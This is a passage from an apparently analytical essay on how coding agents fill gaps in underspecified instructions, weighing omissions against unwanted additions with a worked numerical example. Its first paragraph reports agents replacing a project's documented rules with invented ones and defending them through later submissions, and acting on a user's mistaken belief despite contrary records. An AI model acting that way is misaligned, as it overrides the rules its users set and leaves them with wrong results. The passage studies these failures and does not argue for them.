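The 21 attempts in the last row combine two of Liu and colleagues' categories. In 10, the agent acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it, and in 11 it fixed only the instance the user had reported. In the other 25, the agent replaced one of the project's documented rules with one it had invented, and defended the invented rule through later submissions. This resembles the premature answers in Laban and colleagues' conversations. Most of the remaining failures were of other kinds, such as ignoring a test result that showed the problem or getting stuck in a loop.

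Training an agent to add more or less to its instructions reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while training it to judge better what the user wants can reduce both. Suppose an agent meets 100 gaps in its instructions, and the user would want it to add something in 50 of them. The agent thinks an addition is probably welcome in 40 of those 50 and in 15 of the others. If it acts on these judgments, it leaves out 10 things the user wanted and adds 15 they didn't. Training it never to add anything removes the 15 unwanted additions but raises the omissions from 10 to 50. Training it to add something every time removes the omissions but raises the unwanted additions from 15 to 50. An agent with better judgment, which thinks an addition is welcome in 47 of the first 50 and three of the others, makes only three mistakes of each kind.

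The available evidence is consistent with this picture but doesn't confirm all of it. When Liu and colleagues told agents to treat the instruction as evidence and not as the whole specification, all eight models met more of the requirements at the first submission, with gains of 16 to 34 percentage points. But the scoring counts only the five requirements, so an agent that also rewrote an unrelated part of the program would lose no points unless it broke one of them. The test therefore doesn't measure how many unwanted additions the agents made.

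The 2025 guides show the same trade-off from the other side. Developers made their models follow instructions more literally, then warned people to spell out things that earlier models had supplied without being asked. They gave no figures for either error. In the programmers' complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, agents broke explicit limits more often than they misread requests, so greater literalness could prevent many errors. Those logs can't be used to determine how the balance changed from one model to the next. To find out, researchers would need to test successive models from the same developer on tasks with something missing and on complete tasks where any addition is a mistake.

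Clarifying questions can reduce both errors, but they take the user's time. In the shop owner's case, asking whether to retry failed payments would only lead the owner to confirm the mistake. The agent would have to read the records first, then tell the owner that most of the timed-out orders had already gone through and ask whether to retry only the rest. The owner could answer that in seconds, but an agent that can ask it has already inferred most of what the owner needs.
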